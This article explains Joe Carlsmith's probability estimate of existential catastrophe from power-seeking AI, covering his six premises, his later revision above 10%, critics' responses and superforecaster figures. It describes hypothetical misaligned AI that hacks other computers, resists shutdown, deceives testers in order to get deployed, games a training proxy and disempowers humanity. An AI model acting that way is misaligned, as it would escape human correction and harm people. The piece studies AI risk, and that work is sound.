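# Joe Carlsmith's Estimate of Existential Risk from AI, as Discussed on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2023

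## What the estimate measures and how it was calculated

In episode 152 of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, released on 19 May 2023, Rob Wiblin interviewed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then a Senior Research Analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (transcript in Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris 2023, *#152*). The conversation lasted almost three and a half hours and was mostly about simulation arguments, decision theory and infinite ethics. In roughly the last thirteen minutes, Wiblin asked how worried Carlsmith had ended up being about AI. Carlsmith gave two estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. His report of April 2021 had put it at about 5%, but he came to think this was too low, and in May 2022 he added a note to the report raising it to above 10%.

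The note did not include a new breakdown, so only the 5% estimate has a supporting calculation. That calculation depends on a few terms that Carlsmith uses more strictly than most people do.

Both figures are credences, meaning degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The 5% is how strongly Carlsmith expected an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 after studying the arguments for it. It can't be measured as a frequency, because the period to 2070 will happen only once. Loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures human civilisation could realistically reach. Extinction is one example, and another could be a world in which people survive but have permanently lost control of what happens next.

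Carlsmith's estimate concerns what he calls APS systems, which are AI systems with three properties. They have advanced capabilities, which means they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, hacking and persuasion. They do agentic planning, which means they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. They also have strategic awareness, which means their model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or losing power over people and the environment. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans in this sense but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. An APS system need not be superintelligent, and could be brilliant at hacking but mediocre at everything else.

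Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that a system's designers did not intend and that results from a problem with its objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is not misaligned, because its objective was the right one. Carlsmith's example of misalignment without much danger is a program that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to town A and none to town B. People could be badly hurt, but they could also switch the program off. If the same program hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted removal from the grid, that would be misaligned power-seeking, which is misaligned behaviour that involves gaining or keeping power. Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because a harmful system that does not seek power can do only as much damage as its existing power allows, and it will not resist attempts to stop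 it.

### The argument as Carlsmith put it on air

On the podcast, Carlsmith said that people are trying very hard to build something that looks like "a second advanced species on this planet", made up of agents that can do science, use technology and outthink humans. That kind of intelligence accounts for the human impact on the Earth so far. He compared building more of it to playing with a hotter fire than civilisation has ever handled, one that could get irreversibly out of control.

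Such systems would seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Wiblin compared them to people, who want quite different things from life but nearly all try to stay alive and have some money. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence. Carlsmith agreed that it is the basic argument, but added that there is more to say about why commercially useful systems would have goals. The rest of the case is about human conduct. Many organisations will be able to build these systems and will have strong reasons to, their caution will vary, and coordination among them will be hard. Carlsmith therefore found it "very disturbingly plausible" that people will build agents they neither understand nor control.

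The written report gives a small experimental example of AI systems learning to acquire resources without being directly rewarded for it. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders even locked ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith concedes that this is a toy example, that it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and that the researchers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

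One obvious objection is that many intelligent humans don't seek much power. Carlsmith answers that this reflects their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes so much effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. A stronger objection, which he takes seriously, is that training might produce systems that never consider power-seeking plans, even if their objectives are flawed in other ways. He treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false, and he lists this step among those where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

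### Why he wrote it out as a chain of premises

Carlsmith gave Wiblin several reasons for writing the report. He expected to spend much more time on AI risk and wanted to vet the argument himself first. He was also responding to complaints, made partly on Wiblin's podcast, that nobody had set out the case clearly and that it failed without certain assumptions. He thought the first complaint was fair but disagreed with the second.

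Carlsmith also wanted to correct the impression that the field is a collection of unrelated worries. In the transcript that Wiblin and colleagues published, he describes people talking of a "Yudkowsky argument" and then of a first and a second "Paul Christiano argument", after two well-known researchers on AI risk. Carlsmith thought most of these scenarios share one underlying concern, agents seeking power. The case therefore does not depend on a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it, or on a single system taking over the world. The report illustrates the second point with chimpanzees, which have lost any say in their own future even though no one person or government rules the planet. Many competing AI systems could leave humans in the same position.

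A faster takeoff would still matter because it would leave less time to notice and fix failures. Carlsmith claims only that serious risk remains without one.

Carlsmith told Wiblin that he mainly wanted to lay out the issues and give the debate a structure, and that the probability was "a kind of loose subjective estimate" added at the end. He included it because two people can agree that there is a "significant risk" when one means 1% and the other means 50%, and because a figure for each step lets critics say exactly where they disagree.

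### The six premises

Each premise after the first has a conditional probability, which is the probability that it is true if the earlier premises are true. The 40% that Carlsmith gives to the fifth premise, for instance, is his credence that AI will disempower humanity if the first four premises are true. All six premises concern the period up to 2070.

The first premise is that it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Carlsmith put this at 65%, based on his own view of AI progress and Open Philanthropy's research into it. A model that Ajeya Cotra built for Open Philanthropy put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the first artificial general intelligence was 2038. Surveys of experts were less consistent. In 2017 the median respondent gave a probability of more than 30% or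 more than 50%, depending on how the surveyors asked the question, that machines would outperform workers at every task by 2066, but only 3% or 10% that labour would be fully automated by then. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65%, but he thought a figure under 10% would be oddly confident.

Carlsmith gave an 80% chance that, if such systems are feasible, there will be strong incentives to build them. Running a company, designing experiments and winning a campaign all seem to require planning with a broad understanding of the situation, so systems that can do this should be in demand. He uses "incentives" to include cases where nobody wants the dangerous property for itself. For example, if the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables. Likewise, planning and awareness might be by-products of training methods aimed at something else.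 The remaining 20% is mostly the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead. Carlsmith was wary of his own intuition here, because claims like "humans use ability Y for this task, so AI will need Y too" have a poor record.

The third premise is that APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that are still at least superficially attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gave it a 40% probability. One reason to expect this difficulty is that developers mostly train systems on a measurable proxy for what they want, and a system can score well on the proxy without doing what they want. For example, an AI rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-racing course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even training on a perfect measure may not produce the matching motive. Evolution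 selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans invented birth control. A system clever enough to know what its testers want might also behave well in order to get deployed, so good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave afterward.

He still gave a 60% chance that the premise was false, partly because it covers only the inputs the system will actually receive. Making a system safe on every physically possible input seemed very difficult to him, but developers have some control over which inputs it receives and what it is able to do. Training hard against visible power-seeking might also help a lot. Deception, too, is a fairly specific behaviour, since the system has to care about the longer term, gain enough from being deployed and escape detection by people looking for deception.

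The fourth premise is that some deployed APS systems will encounter situations in which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith's estimate of 65% reflects his pessimism about the number of actors involved. If the unsafe systems are tempting to use, the least careful organisations will use them first and put pressure on the rest, and he saw little in the record on climate change to suggest that governments would coordinate well. He weighed this against the likelihood of "warning shots", which are smaller, earlier failures that alert people to the problem, and against companies' strong incentive to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

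Carlsmith put the probability that a very expensive disaster would lead to the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity at 40%. He thought things would already look dire if the first four premises held, because the causes of the failures would probably remain: an unsolved technical problem, strong commercial incentives and many actors. But the loss of all human control is a far more extreme outcome than several hurricanes' worth of damage. Disasters provoke recalls, laws and treaties, and Carlsmith points out that societies have held back from human cloning and, after well-known accidents, from nuclear power.

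The last premise says that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gave it 95% but admitted that he had not thought about it much. The premise would be false if AI systems created a good future anyway, perhaps because intelligent minds tend toward similar values, or because the systems' own lives would be worth a great deal. He gave little weight to the idea that sufficiently intelligent minds will converge on what is objectively right. He allowed that sharing power with AI might one day be the correct choice, but he objected to the scenario in the premise because nobody would have chosen it.

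### From the premises to 5%

The last column multiplies the credences in order, so each entry is Carlsmith's implied probability that every premise down to that row is true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
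| 4. Deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These credences imply a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar failure of this kind within the period, more than two and a half times the chance of the catastrophe itself. They also imply that, if APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them, the chance of catastrophe along this path is only about 10% (5.1 divided by 52). The 10% figure later bothered Carlsmith and was one reason he raised the estimate.

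The estimate is most sensitive to the two premises Carlsmith put at 40%. Raising the probability of the third premise from 40% to 80% and leaving the others unchanged doubles the estimate to 10.3%. Raising the probability of the sixth could add only a fraction of a percentage point.

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to the 5.1% product, because the premises do not cover every route to the outcome. A system might escape from a laboratory that did not intend to release it. Someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that does not meet the APS definition might still seek power. So strictly, 5.1% is a lower bound on his estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, and his own figure was nearer 6% or 7%. He called the adjustment unprincipled and said the difference was noise.

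As a cross-check, the report uses a shorter version of the argument with three premises. The first is unchanged, at 65%. The second, at 35%, is the longer argument's third premise without the assumption of strong incentives. The third, at 20%, is that deployed systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale, given the first two premises. The product is 4.55%, or about 4.6%, which is close to the result of the longer calculation.

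Multiplying the probabilities of several premises can bias the answer downward, a concern Carlsmith partly had in mind when he wrote the short version. But he deliberately made the two sets of numbers consistent, after long practice at thinking in six steps, and he doubted that the exercise did much to remove the bias. The match shows that his estimates were consistent, but it is much weaker evidence for the figure than a match between two independent estimates would have been.

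### How firm the number is, and what it leaves out

Carlsmith's total estimate was about 1% when he used low-end guesses for every premise and about 40% when he used high-end ones. (In an online discussion of the draft, he gave the bottom of the range as 0.1%.) Drawing the inputs at random from ranges narrowed the spread somewhat, but that method misses some of the correlations between the premises. Even his central estimate varied between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day. His stated 5% is therefore a rough judgment rather than a measurement, and he said readers should treat it as tentative. He added that upward variation might be more worrying.

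Carlsmith raised two further doubts, both of which are reasons to suspect that the number is too high. He felt that his scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that such detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways nobody discussed at the time. He also noted that the people he talks to most about AI risk are, like him, heavily selected for worrying about it. He had already tried, "hazily", to allow for both doubts in his credences.

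The estimate is also narrow in scope. It covers only the period up to 2070, and Carlsmith said that a later date would raise the figure. Assuming that sufficiently advanced systems do get built would raise it too, because he put the chance that they would not be feasible by 2070 at more than a third. The estimate excludes misuse, in which people cause harm with AI that does what they want, and any catastrophe that misaligned AI might cause without seeking power. His 5% is therefore not a forecast of the total existential risk from AI, and it is directly comparable with another person's figure only if both cover the same dates and kinds of disaster.

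## Why the estimate rose from 5% to above 10%

Near the end of the episode, Wiblin asked whether a couple of years of thinking and talking about AI risk had left Carlsmith more or less worried. Carlsmith said that 5% had come to seem too low. He attributed the change to flaws in his earlier reasoning rather than to new facts about AI. He had raised the estimate to above 10% in a note added to the report in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the alarm that followed the release can't explain the change.

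One reason was that Carlsmith noticed he was more scared than his number implied. He imagined that people really were building superintelligent agents that would be out in the world. His credences implied that he would then be about 90% confident of things turning out fine, but he did not think he would feel nearly that confident. In the transcript that Wiblin and colleagues published, he also gives this scenario a "very high probability", which is hard to reconcile with the 52% implied by his first two credences in 2021. Either his expectations about AI had changed by 2023 or he was speaking loosely.

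Carlsmith also thought that someone who puts the risk so low should have better stories about how things go well. When people explained to him how the problem would get solved, he didn't feel very reassured. This is a fair challenge, since anyone who is 90% confident that things will go well should be able to say roughly why. But he had warned in the report that detailed visions of the future are generally wrong, and that is as true of success stories as of disaster stories. People sometimes cope with dangers in ways that nobody described beforehand.

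Finally, he had spent a little time on alternative models that set up the argument and assigned the credences differently, and these gave "substantially higher numbers". This might have been his strongest reason if he had finished the models, but he got pulled into other work. On the podcast he did not say how they worked or what estimates they gave. The report's three-premise version can't be one of them, because its estimate was slightly below the original figure.

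Carlsmith called the note a "half-intermediate measure", so "above 10%" is a stopgap lower bound that could mean 12% or 40%. Describing the change as a move "from 5% to 10%" makes his view sound more precise than what he has stated.

### What the 2021 credences imply

The mismatch that bothered Carlsmith follows from his six credences. The arithmetic here is not his, but it arrives at two figures he has used. If premise 1 is true, so that building APS systems is possible and affordable, its 65% drops out of the multiplication:

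0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 7.9%

That leaves a 92% chance of avoiding this catastrophe, the figure Carlsmith gave in a May 2023 essay. If premise 2 is also granted, the risk is 9.9%, or about 10% as stated earlier. This roughly matches the "90%" chance of being fine that he mentioned on air.

So even complete certainty about the first two premises would leave the product just short of 10%. To exceed 10%, Carlsmith needs higher credences somewhere in premises 3 to 6, or more weight on routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. The one or two percentage points he originally allowed for such routes would bring the total just above 10%, but only if the first two premises were both close to certain. With those two left at 65% and 80%, the combined probability of the other four has to roughly double, from 9.9% to 19.2%. Raising both of his 40% credences to 56% would be enough, so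 modest changes could account for the gap between the two published estimates.

Some of the gap between Carlsmith's fear and his estimate may come from a change of scenario. Carlsmith (2021) deliberately set a low bar for advanced capabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He wanted a condition that any dangerous system would meet, and he accepted that some systems meeting it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. On the podcast, though, he imagined superintelligent agents, and in the essay he imagined a machine that outstrips people in science, strategy and persuasion, then billions of such machines, then full superintelligence. He could consistently give a 10% chance of catastrophe if APS systems exist and a much higher one if superintelligence does.

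### When a change of mind is a sign of error

The May 2023 essay is about predictable updating, meaning changes in belief that a person could have foreseen. It includes a rule that people should give at most a 1/x chance to any one of their credences later growing x-fold. Someone at 5% should give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 50%.

The rule holds because today's credence should equal the average of one's possible future credences, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose a person at 5% thought there was a 60% chance of ending up at 10%. Even if every other possibility took them to zero, the average would be 6%, so 5% would be too low. The rule is most restrictive for very low credences. Anyone who adopts the philosopher David Thorstad's figure of 0.00002% has to be at least 99.99% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise their estimate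 above 0.2%.

Carlsmith points out that this doesn't prevent a rational person from predicting the direction of their next change of mind, though people often think it does. If you are 99% sure who won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your confidence is about to rise to 100%. That likely small rise is balanced by a 1% chance that your confidence will fall to zero.

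Carlsmith illustrates a foreseeable rise in worry with an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat on a river, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. If there is one, you think there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you. Your chance of dying is now 8%. But you are 80% confident that you will see no sign, which would raise your chance of dying to 10%, so you expect to become more worried even though you will still think you will probably survive.

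In 2021, Carlsmith thought that APS systems would more likely than not be feasible by 2070, and that catastrophe was unlikely even if they were. He should therefore have expected his estimate to rise from 5.1% toward 7.9% as it became clear that such systems were coming, but this alone would not have taken it above 10%.

By his own rule, Carlsmith should have thought in 2021 that his estimate was less than 50% likely to more than double. He wrote that he may have seen enough worrying evidence since then to justify the change, but that he may also have just been wrong, in which case it was best to "just say oops". One doubling is weak evidence of bad reasoning, since the rule allows it almost half the time. He also raised what seems to be stronger evidence: his 5% suggested that he expected the arguments for catastrophe to look weaker as he learned more, but he doubted that he would have said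 so if asked.

He also warns against applying the rule too strictly to human beings. Someone asked for the probability that the next US president will be a potato might say one in 10^50, and a moment later one in 10^40. Under the rule, they should have been almost certain that they would never make such a jump, but they never had a precise credence. The same may be true of a figure like 5%. Carlsmith thinks it is worse to defend an old number for the sake of consistency than to move quickly to a better one.

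### Whether to trust fear in advance

Carlsmith blames his error partly on his gut, which he thinks responds badly to things that are still abstract. In the essay he imagines a person who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". Before seeing it, the person puts the risk of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But if the model does turn out to be scary smart, seeing it will frighten them, and their estimate will jump to 50%. If they had foreseen this reaction and trusted it, their overall estimate would have been 42% from the start.

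Their inconsistency could also cost them money. Suppose they agree in advance that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. At 20% the ticket looks to be worth $20, so this is a good deal. When the time comes they value it at $50, and they still have to sell it for $30. (Carlsmith sets aside the awkward question of how anyone would collect.)

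This assumes that the later fear is worth trusting, which is not always true. Carlsmith gives the counterexample of a person with a flying phobia who knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they board. That person should not raise their estimate now. A calm estimate made in advance can be better than one made later in fear, and Carlsmith accepts that deciding which to trust is "a judgment call".

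On AI, he trusts his future self's view over his current one, because his future self will have seen much more of what happened. He also thinks that being close to something can help a person understand what it means in a way that knowing the facts does not. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith would trust the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty is. He applies the principle in both directions, so if his future self finds advanced AI less frightening than expected, he should count that as evidence too.

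The reply is reasonable, but it supports his present fear less than it may seem to. Carlsmith's future self has more data, and in 2022 Carlsmith could only guess, without that data, how his future self would feel. We can also recognise a fear of flying as a phobia because there are good records of how often planes crash, and no such record exists for superintelligent agents. The exercise can expose an inconsistency in his views, but it can't show other people that he is right about the agents. If, on reflection, he thinks the risk given such agents is well above 10%, his overall estimate has to reflect that.

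### The first two premises by late 2026

Carlsmith had imagined encountering advanced AI directly, and some of that AI now exists. How much this should change his estimate depends on what the first two premises require.

Premise 1 requires that people can affordably build an APS system with all three defining properties. The system may consist of many smaller ones and need not be able to do everything, but it has to more or less fully automate some set of tasks that bring real power.

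The clearest evidence on capability comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) described frontier AI as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. In mid-2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. By the end of 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's internal models.

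The cost is also low. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the hundreds of papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 open problems and got results on 372, or 9%, a success rate that is low for a tool but would be extraordinary for a mathematician. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

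Mathematics is less clearly a task that brings power, though Carlsmith's list of such tasks includes scientific research. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, but he expected people who understood the new ideas to eventually put some of them to practical use. For now, the results are better evidence of research ability than of power. Work that still involves a mathematician, like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also falls short of full automation.

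Carlsmith's planning condition is easier to meet, since he counted even AlphaGo as a planner. By the spring of 2023, people were already building programs such as Auto-GPT, which have a language model pursue a goal over many steps. Strategic awareness is harder to judge. A chatbot can explain what would happen if an AI system had more computing power or if people tried to switch it off, but Carlsmith also requires the system to use that understanding when it makes its own plans. A system's ability to prove a theorem doesn't show whether it can do this.

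Premise 1 looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2021. With 44 years left until Carlsmith's deadline, a credence of 95% seems defensible. Replacing his 65% with that figure raises the original product from 5.1% to 7.5%.

Premise 2 requires strong incentives to build and deploy systems with all three properties. Incentives to automate research are not enough, because tools without strategic awareness might do the valuable work, which was Carlsmith's main doubt. The October results fit that doubt fairly well. A system that takes in a problem and returns a proof does not need to model its own power, and Leech and colleagues infer from the low cost that OpenAI did not use the swarms of 10,000 agents seen in earlier work. But those swarms show that developers are willing to pay for agents, and several companies now openly aim to build superintelligence. Raising the probability of premise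 2 to 95% as well brings the product to 8.9%.

These developments can account for most of a rise from 5% to 10%, as in the river example. They provide little evidence about premises 3 to 5, which concern how hard it is to make such systems safe, whether people deploy unsafe ones, and whether anyone can contain the damage.

### What Carlsmith has said since

Two months before the podcast, Carlsmith released *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023), a condensed text for *Essays on Longtermism*, which Oxford University Press published in 2025. In the conclusion, he puts the risk at "greater than 10%". He words the claim slightly differently from the original, giving the chance that he will live to see AI permanently disempower humanity, without mentioning 2070. Although the book is dated 2025, the figure repeats his lower bound from 2022.

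Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October 2025. He was due to start in mid-November at Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written principles that describe how it should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That could mean anything from 10% to 99%, so it doesn't show that his estimate had risen again. The statement also isn't directly comparable with the 2021 figure because it is broader, with no deadline and no restriction to the path that the six premises describe.

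In the post, he explains more fully his second reason for raising the estimate, the lack of good stories. By then he had spent much of a year writing out the most promising plan he could find for building superintelligence safely. The plan relied on either luck or weaker AI systems solving the problem in time. He judged it "nowhere near good enough" and said working through it had made him more pessimistic.

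He took the job anyway because he thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked, and because he believed he could do useful work there. He acknowledged that his salary, any shares he held and his colleagues' views might distort his judgment. Those pressures would mostly push him to play down the danger, so his double-digit estimate is somewhat more notable.

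In a 2026 essay written while he was at Anthropic, Carlsmith argues for being able to slow or halt AI development when safety requires it. The percentages in the essay are assumptions in worked examples. In one, two rival countries face a 50% or 60% chance of extinction if one of them rushes to build superintelligence, and 10% if neither does. In another, he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and concludes that a delay would be worthwhile if safety research reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. The exact threshold depends on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or the lives of people now alive. He thought reductions of this size were quite achievable for at least a few years.

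## Whether multiplying premises gives a reliable number

Carlsmith's six credences could each be sensible and still give a bad answer when multiplied. In the report, Carlsmith names three ways this can happen. People may not fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true, and so treat the premises as less connected than they are. They may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the answer. And the catastrophe could happen even though one of the premises is false.

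A made-up example shows how much failing to update can matter. Half the students on a course are well prepared and have a 90% chance of passing any exam, while the other half have a 10% chance. A student picked at random has a 50% chance of passing each of three exams, so a careless forecaster multiplies the three 50% chances together and gets a 12.5% chance of passing them all. The correct figure is 36.5%, because a student who passes one exam is probably well prepared. Passing the first exam raises the chance of passing the second to 82%, and passing both raises the chance of passing the third to 89%.

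Reluctance to be confident also compounds as premises are added. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't give the conclusion more than 73% with three premises, 53% with six or 28% with twelve, however good the evidence is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and gave Trump very little chance.

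Carlsmith replies that short arguments have their own bias. Reducing a claim to one or two premises, or simply guessing at the conclusion, can hide steps that all have to happen. He later gave the extreme example of being struck by lightning on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone who estimates the probability of that as a single event is likely to be badly wrong. Carlsmith thinks the skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides, and he doubts that three premises are too many for this one: AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be hard, and people have to fail.

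### Critics who think the method gives too low a number

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, thinks Carlsmith committed the fallacy. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2^n. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the multi-step format.

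Soares's numbers weaken this charge. For the three-premise version of the argument he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick guesses for the six-premise version came to 69%. Doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, but he and Carlsmith differ by more than seventy. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about AI and about how people will respond to it.

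The fallacy may still explain some of it. Carlsmith told Soares that he had been considering raising his credence in premise 5, because a trillion dollars of damage and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than he had allowed. A fast takeoff or generally incompetent institutions could make several premises true together. But he saw no obvious reason for the technical difficulty of making AI safe to depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond. Soares would dispute the point about timing, since he expects much better odds if advanced AI comes after 2070.

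Soares also wants forecasters to try the same method on survival. Suppose humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If someone gave these probabilities of, for illustration, 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Carlsmith found this helpful but answered that the result depends on whether survival requires all three. If humanity would certainly survive with all three and had a 40% chance otherwise, the overall chance of survival would be 53.5%. The exercise is a good test of whether someone's credences about catastrophe and survival are consistent, but there is no more reason to think it unbiased than Carlsmith's chain.

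Carlsmith doubted that catastrophes outside the six premises accounted for anything like half the risk. Nearly every scenario he knew of involved strong incentives and a hard technical problem, and the later premises are part of almost any AI catastrophe.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, thinks the premises lead readers to ask whether some particular AI system will take over, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that could. He compares this to a board game, where good players look for positions from which they can expect to win. The difference matters when there are many developers. If 50 of them each had an independent 2% chance of a disastrous deployment, the chance of at least one disaster would be 64%. Lifland's own credences in the premises multiply to 30%.

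Carlsmith agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on reaching such a state, but he thought "winning" was too broad a target because it includes human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. His 2070 deadline also makes the requirement weaker than Lifland's framing suggests, because humanity could reach that year without a catastrophe and still be in danger.

### Critics who think the risk is overstated

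A long chain can also give a low answer because the outcome really is unlikely. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, complains that people around him treated Soares's post as having settled the matter. A careful breakdown may give lower estimates because the method is biased or because the catastrophe needs several separate things to go wrong. Sempere would put some probability on each explanation, and he thinks that AI risk does need several things to go wrong. His logic seems right to me, because showing that a method can be biased doesn't show how much it was biased here.

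He also distrusts long arguments built on imprecise concepts. His example is the tax on land values, which in theory doesn't distort anyone's decisions because nobody can make more land. The reasoning looks sound, but someone has to measure what the land alone is worth, and that step can introduce inefficiency. The concepts of "power-seeking" and "strategic awareness" could hide similar problems. Carlsmith accepts this and says his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market.

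Sempere is less sceptical of Carlsmith's number than this suggests. He is criticising people who put the risk at 70% or 80%, and his own estimates are about 40% for premise 1 and about 10% for doom. If both estimates cover the period to 2070, they imply a 25% chance of catastrophe once APS systems are feasible, about three times what Carlsmith's 2021 credences imply.

David Thorstad's estimate is much further away, at 0.00002%. He devoted three parts of his series on exaggerated risks to Carlsmith's report. In a later part about pandemics, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) argues that people who worry about the long-term future forget how small probabilities can be. In his view, the chance of an existential catastrophe from some cause could be one in a hundred, 10^-10 or even 10^-50, so anyone who proposes a high figure should give a detailed argument for it.

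That demand is fair, and it applies to very low figures too. Thorstad's result depends mainly on two credences, 0.1% for premise 3 and 0.5% for premise 5. A person needs a detailed argument about AI, not just a general presumption against catastrophe, to be 99.9% sure that safe systems won't be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones.

One of Thorstad's more specific doubts is about instrumental convergence. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he examines mathematical attempts to prove that agents with a wide range of goals would seek power, including one by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and another by Alexander Turner and colleagues. He concludes that these attempts don't establish what the argument for catastrophe needs. Carlsmith can accept this, because he avoided relying on models of agents that maximise a utility function. But anyone who is nearly certain of premises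 3 and 4 because of these proofs has reason to be less confident.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when people are unsure of each conditional probability by orders of magnitude. Suppose two premises each have a probability of either 10% or 90%, and you can't tell which. The average product is 25%, but in three of the four equally likely cases the risk is 9% or lower. Bates's best estimate of AI risk is about 1.6%, and Bates thinks the true figure is more likely than not below 3%. The calculation describes the spread of possible answers well, but the average is still the relevant credence for someone deciding what to do, because they can't rule out the case where the risk is 81%.

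### What the superforecasters thought

Open Philanthropy, then Carlsmith's employer, recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term questions. Twenty-one of them, including ten classed as AI experts, gave a probability for each premise and for the whole argument in September 2022. They first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could make a final update in May 2023, and Good Judgment took the median of the last forecasts.

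The table compares those medians with the credences of Carlsmith and three reviewers. The products come from simple multiplication, and the last row gives each person's or group's own overall estimate.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares | Lifland | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 20% |
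| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% | 30% | 0.00002% |
| Own overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 77% or more | 30% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises together a probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They gave the last three 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. So they thought it more likely than he did that people will build such systems and have trouble making them safe, but far less likely that the trouble will end in catastrophe.

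Their overall estimate of 1% is five times the product of their medians. This gap isn't necessarily a correction for the multiple-stage fallacy, which the survey asked them about, because the product of the medians doesn't have to equal the median overall estimate. In September 2022 the mismatch went the other way. The medians for the six premises multiplied to 0.9%, while the median overall estimate was 0.3%. Some individuals were also inconsistent. One gave 15% overall with six credences that multiply to 0.4%, and another's overall answer was "20% or around 0%".

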